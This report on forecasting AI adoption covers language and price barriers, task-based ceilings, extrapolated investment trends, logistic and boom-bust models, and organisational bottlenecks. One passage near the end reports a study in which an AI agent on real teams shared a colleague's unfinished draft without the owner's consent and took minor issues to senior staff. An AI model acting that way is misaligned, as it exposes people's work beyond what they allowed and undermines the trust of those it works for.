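**Language.** Countries where most people speak a language with little digital text, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict, according to Microsoft. Models can improve quickly in a language. On a standard knowledge test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese, while GPT-4o scored 89% and 80%. Korean use of ChatGPT surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. Microsoft therefore credits better language support for much of Asia's growth. This explanation fits Japan less well, because use there rose fastest in early 2026, several months after GPT-5 came out. Microsoft also mentions Japan's new national policies, and models were improving in other ways at the same time. Speakers of smaller languages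 may wait much longer for good models, since companies have less reason to serve them.

A product with one world price can be worth buying in one country and not in another. Murugan and colleagues put average white-collar pay at $7,778 a month in the United States and $1,740 in India, after adjusting for local prices. If a paid AI plan saves 2% of working time, the saving is worth about $156 a month to the American and $35 to the Indian. Suppose the plan costs $20 in both countries and Indian prices are a quarter of American ones. The plan then costs the Indian worker the equivalent of $80, more than it saves. Such workers can still use free versions, but these usually limit how much they can use AI. Price therefore limits intensity of use more than the adoption rate, and could by itself produce the historical pattern in which technologies reach many countries but are used more in some than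 in others.

**Restrictions.** Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its chatbot in China or Russia, so the two companies' data cover little of the AI use there. Microsoft's count includes local services such as Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Russia's GigaChat, though its coverage of both countries is weak. A ban on foreign models lowers a country's adoption ceiling only if local ones are much worse or also hard to get. Microsoft ranks Russia and Iran among the fifteen economies where AI use is growing fastest, with 25% and 31% more users per head in the first quarter of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, but it also has the least data on these countries.

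## Forecasts that model the causes of adoption

A fitted curve describes how fast adoption has grown but not why. That is enough while conditions stay the same, but it alone cannot show what would happen if prices stopped falling or firms learned to reorganise sooner. Some forecasters therefore model the causes, such as how many tasks AI can do, how much money goes into computing and how long organisations take to change. These forecasts need more assumptions than a curve, but readers can check each one separately.

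### A ceiling built from tasks

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, published a forecast of this kind in 2025. Arnon, in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, counts tasks rather than users:

productivity gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × cost saving on those tasks × adoption rate

Arnon estimates that 40% of labour income comes from work that generative AI could do, and assumes that the same holds for GDP. He also assumes that firms will find it worthwhile to use AI on only 23% of that work, which puts the ceiling on adoption at 9.2% of GDP. He averages seven studies of AI at work to get a saving of 25% of labour costs. If labour earns 60% of income, full adoption would raise productivity by 0.092 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 1.4%.

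Arnon lets these values change over time. He expects the affected share of GDP to reach about 15% within two decades and the saving to reach 40%, which together give 3.6%. He projects 3.7% for 2075.

Arnon bases his timeline for AI adoption on personal computers, the internet, cloud computing and smartphones. He dates each from its first mass-market product, such as the IBM PC in 1981 or the iPhone in 2007. After ten years, between 40% and 50% of workers were using each technology, and growth in use then slowed sharply. He extracts the pattern common to all four and extends it to 35 years. With this timeline, AI's projected contribution to annual productivity growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of 0.2 in 2032. The projection has AI raising output by 1.5% by 2035 and by nearly 3% by 2055.

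The timeline combines different units. The figures for computers and the internet count workers, the cloud figure counts everyone employed at a firm that uses it, and the smartphone figure counts industries in which at least 2% of job advertisements mention the technology. None of them counts tasks, as the formula requires. The distinction matters for AI because about 45% of American workers used generative AI at work in May 2026, but it assisted only about 6% of work hours.

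The ceiling depends most on the assumption that 23% of exposed work is worth doing with AI. Arnon takes this figure from a 2024 study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues. In computer vision, a firm often has to train a system for each task. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, show why such fixed costs matter. If preparing a system costs $50,000 and each use saves $2, the firm needs 25,000 uses to break even. A large firm is more likely to reach that number, so the ceiling depends on firm size. A general chatbot needs much less preparation, which suggests that 23% is too low for generative AI. If half of the exposed work were worth doing with AI, the projected gain would more than double.

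Survey data may soon test the ceiling. The share of work hours that AI assists grew about 28% a year from summer 2024 to spring 2026, when it was 6.3%. At that pace it would pass 9.2% in late 2027, or in late 2028 if growth resumed from August's lower figure of 5.3%. Hours are not the same as GDP, and AI may contribute little in some assisted hours. Even so, a share well above 10% by 2030 would be hard to reconcile with a ceiling that Arnon expects to reach 15% only in the 2040s.

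### Extending the inputs

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extrapolates the inputs to AI development and sets no ceiling on adoption. It assumes that recent growth in computing, investment, data and electricity will continue unless there is an obvious reason it would stop. The computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continues, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much computing as those of 2025, on hardware costing about $200 billion.

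The forecast is based on a loop in which investment buys computing, computing improves the models, better models earn more revenue, and the revenue justifies more investment. Epoch AI has detailed evidence that more computing brings better benchmark scores. The link from better models to revenue depends on customers adopting them, and the main evidence for this is that revenue at leading AI companies had been tripling each year. Revenue has since grown faster. Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined annualised revenue of about $130 billion in autumn 2026, so one more tripling would bring it close to $400 billion.

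Epoch AI gives three credible reasons why the trends might break before 2030. Investors or governments could change course, chips or electricity could run short, or AI could automate much of its own research and speed up growth. By Epoch AI's figures, a leading training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power, and that total is expected to grow 2.3-fold a year. If training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, a single run would need all the installed computing power within five to seven years, just beyond the forecast.

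The Penn Wharton and Epoch AI forecasts are hard to reconcile. Arnon projects that AI will raise American output by roughly 0.6% by 2030, or about $180 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. Epoch AI's trend implies that AI companies will earn hundreds of billions of dollars before then. Some of that money would come from consumers and from other countries, but American firms would still be spending a large part of their gains from AI on AI services. Either the gains are larger than Arnon projects or many customers are paying for benefits they have yet to receive.

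### When the ceiling rises

The main objection to a fixed ceiling is that AI keeps improving, so the set of tasks worth doing with it keeps growing. A logistic curve can allow for this. Let A be the share of tasks done with AI and K the share worth doing with it, which grows at a rate c:

dA/dt = qA(1 − A/K), with K = K₀e^(ct)

Write x for A/K, the fraction of the ceiling already reached. Then

dx/dt = x(q(1 − x) − c)

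If q is greater than c, x settles at 1 − c/q. A is then a constant fraction of a ceiling that grows exponentially at rate c, so A grows at the same rate.

Suppose q is 0.8 and c is 0.4 a year, so adoption settles at half the ceiling. At the start, 10% of tasks are worth doing with AI, and firms use it for 5% of all tasks.

| Year | Rising ceiling | Adoption under the rising ceiling | Adoption if the ceiling stays at 10% | Exponential forecast |
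|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 22% | 11% | 8% | 11% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| 6 | 100% | 55% | 10% | 55% |
| 8 | 100% | 86% | 10% | 123% |

Adoption matches the exponential exactly until the ceiling reaches 100%, shortly before year 6. It then follows an ordinary logistic curve from its inflection point. During the exponential phase, a forecaster who assumed a fixed ceiling would have predicted a plateau that never came, while one who extrapolated the exponential would have been right until adoption passed 50%.

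The growth rate in this example measures how fast the technology improves, but adoption can keep growing for years after the technology stops improving. If models stopped improving in year 4, the ceiling would stay at 50%, and adoption would still rise from 25% to 42% by year 6 and 48% by year 8.

Only evidence about the ceiling can show whether it is rising. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* describes research that found AI improving across many workplace tasks at once, without sudden jumps, which fits a steadily rising ceiling. The share of British firms that considered AI irrelevant to them also fell by 13 percentage points in a year. Neither finding shows that the ceiling grows by a constant percentage, which the exponential result requires.

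### Two curves multiplied

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) build the same idea into a model of the American economy in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. One logistic curve gives the share of tasks that AI affects. For those tasks, a second logistic curve gives the share of instances, such as individual contract reviews, in which people or firms use AI. The product of the two shares is the share of all work done with AI. The starting values are based on Claude usage data and the Census surveys, while the values for the start of 2030 are assumptions. The fourth and fifth rows of the table follow from the others.

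| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks' performances done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Yearly growth in that share | | 35% | 85% | 140% |
| Yearly rise in the log-odds of the second row | | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

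The rising ceiling accounts for much of the result. In the substantial scenario, AI would do 5.6% of all work in 2030 instead of 12% if its reach stayed at 14% of tasks. All three scenarios share the same long-run limit, 62.4%, the share of workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs. They differ in how fast the economy approaches that limit, how much AI raises productivity on each task, and how hard the change is on workers, for example in how many tasks AI takes over completely.

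Current data on firms and hours point to different scenarios. The log-odds of AI use among American firms rose by 0.50 a year in the Census surveys, almost exactly the pace in the substantial scenario. AI-assisted hours grew by 28% a year, more slowly than in even the modest scenario. One explanation is that many firms have begun to use AI without using it for much. Another is that hours undercount the work of AI agents, which can do a long task after a few minutes of instruction.

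Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the median answers were close to the substantial scenario. The survey measures what the public expects, which is weak evidence about what will happen. The model takes the two logistic curves as given, so it describes the consequences of adoption in far more detail than its causes.

### Booms that turn into busts

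Korinek and colleagues leave out business cycles and financial crises. *Toward a new AI winter?* makes them central. Its model of linked technologies, in which progress in one raises the ceiling of its neighbours, never turns downward until the paper adds supply and investment. For each technology,

supply: dx/dt = bz − kx

demand: dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

investment: dz/dt = αxy − kz

Investment (z) builds supply (x) at the rate b. Demand (y) grows logistically at the rate r, with a ceiling of u, and falls as supply satisfies it. The resulting sales attract new investment. Supply and investment both decay at the rate k. The parameter α sets how readily supply and demand combine to produce sales and investment.

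In a single market with the paper's values, investment dies out if α is below 0.001. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market settles at a steady level. Above about 0.005, it swings between boom and bust indefinitely, because investors respond to high sales by building more supply than the remaining demand can absorb.

Linking the technologies makes the market less stable. With α at only 0.001, ten linked technologies settle down if progress spreads slowly between them, but go through irregular booms and busts if it spreads five times as fast. Two simulations whose starting demand differs by 0.01 soon diverge, so even a forecaster who knew every parameter could not predict when the next bust would come. The ceiling keeps rising, and each boom is generally larger than the one before, until demand collapses to zero. A network dominated by a few heavily connected technologies becomes unstable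 sooner.

This outcome is possible, and neither common method can produce it, but the paper does not estimate how likely it is. Its parameters are illustrative, and the only boom and bust it compares with data is the trade in non-fungible tokens, digital collectibles that people bought largely to resell. The demand equation is also a doubtful description of business AI. It assumes that using AI reduces demand for a while, as a meal reduces hunger, but a firm that uses AI to answer customers needs it again the next day. The account of investment is more plausible. AI companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing based on recent sales, and lower spending by a few heavy users could leave much of that capacity idle even if few firms gave up AI.

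### Organisations, trend lines, costs and thresholds

Forecasters who agree that causes matter disagree about which one limits adoption. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but to transform society only as fast as people and institutions adapt. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. Epoch AI, which generally trusts trends, agrees on this point and expects that any drug approved by 2030 is already in development. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption lags decades behind invention where safety is at stake. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a wider "patient" camp, which expects unreliable models and the difficulty of managing change to slow business adoption significantly.

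The best evidence for this view comes from software, where AI use is heaviest. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but output rose by less. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and led to more requests for revision.

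A bottleneck can reduce the productivity gain from AI. Suppose that writing code takes 40% of the time it takes to produce a piece of software, review takes 20% and everything else takes 40%. If AI makes writing code five times as fast, total time falls to 68% of what it was and output per worker rises by 47%. If review then takes 50% longer, the gain in output shrinks to 28%.

The organisational view is limited as a forecast because it gives no rate. It predicts that adoption will be slower than the improvement in models, which would be true whether adoption doubled in two years or in ten. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that institutions can remove bottlenecks, for example by making drug testing faster, so today's delays do not determine the future pace.

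Extrapolators such as the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser hold that trend lines have been more accurate than the experts who doubted them. The failed plateau forecasts for solar power and AI task length support this view. Extrapolators can also answer the argument that reorganisation will slow adoption. Firms have had to retrain staff and rebuild procedures throughout the past four years, so the measured growth of adoption already includes those delays, and a forecaster who subtracts more for them counts them twice. This argument is strong for forecasts of a year or two but weaker over longer periods, because the firms that have yet to adopt may be those that find reorganisation hardest. It also applies only to trends in adoption, because a trend in task length does not include organisational delays.

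Citadel Securities, a trading firm, expects adoption to flatten because heavier use will drive up the price of computing until AI costs more than the people it would replace. Suppose a person costs $60 to do an hour-long task and an agent needs 20 million tokens for it. At October's average price of $0.56 per million tokens, the agent costs $11, so the price would have to rise more than fivefold before the person became cheaper. If the task needs 100 million tokens, the agent already costs $56, and a small price rise would make the person cheaper. Rising prices would therefore limit long agentic tasks well before they affected ordinary chatbot use.

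Prices have so far fallen, halving for Ramp's customers between March and October 2026. Bills can still rise when prices fall, and token use cannot keep growing faster than the capacity to supply it. The evidence suggests that budgets limit the heaviest users, but there is little sign that cost is keeping other firms from adopting AI.

In *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay from Google DeepMind, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) tie the timing of AI's economic impact to two thresholds: competence, which is skill at individual tasks such as coding or mathematics, and coordination, which is the ability of agents to work together. In a summary, Imas argues that exponential gains in agents' abilities have changed the economy little, partly because people judge AI by what a single agent can do, while organisations compete through combined work. Once coordination is good enough, AI could remove the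 limit on firm size described by the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a firm stops growing when organising more work internally costs more than buying it from others. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), the essay argues that gains in competence change wages and prices gradually, whereas crossing the coordination threshold could change employment, wages and market concentration abruptly.

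A smooth improvement can produce such a jump. Suppose a project passes through 20 hand-offs between agents and fails if any one goes wrong. If each hand-off succeeds 95% of the time, the project succeeds 36% of the time. The project's success rate rises to 82% if each hand-off succeeds 99% of the time, and to 98% if each succeeds 99.9% of the time. A firm might see no use for the agents at the start of a year and hand over whole projects to them by the end. Neither an exponential nor an S-curve fitted to the earlier data would predict the change. Imas recommends tracking coordination directly, which most benchmarks do not do. He expects the effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment or market structure.

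### Agents that fit into existing firms

Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories. Firms might avoid part of that delay with AI agents if they could assign work to an agent as they would to a new employee, with the same instructions, software and deadlines. Adoption would then depend more on price and reliability and less on management. If this doubled the annual rise in the log-odds of adoption among American firms, from 0.5 to 1.0, 90% of firms would be using AI by early 2030 instead of spring 2033. The effect on intensity of use could be much larger, because an agent's hours do not depend on how many hours its user works.

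Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, gives reasons to doubt that agents are ready for this. Executives tell him that in almost every company, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI. These are anecdotes from companies that adopted AI aggressively, and the gains have not spread through those companies. The small teams finish work that used to occupy whole departments, which causes disputes over who does what. Mollick calls AI a "single-player" technology because one person directs one or more agents, and a company with 10,000 users has 10,000 separate accounts.

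He also describes a study in which Google researchers placed an AI agent on more than 20 real teams for five months. The agent got a lot of work done but handled colleagues badly. When someone asked about progress on a poster, it shared a link to an unfinished draft that the owner had not wanted anyone to see. It also took minor problems to senior people. Such mistakes create new work for managers, so an agent that makes them does not fit in without reorganisation.

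Other data show agents working under close human direction. Token use among Ramp's customers still drops on Sundays, when few staff are at work. In open-ended research, where an agent would have to plan its own work, Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. People nevertheless delegate many tasks to AI. Korinek and colleagues cite 2025 data in which about half of the use of Anthropic's chatbot was people giving it a task to complete. The share was about three quarters among businesses that connect their own software to the models. But people choose most of the tasks and check the results, so the supply of human attention still limits how fast use can grow.
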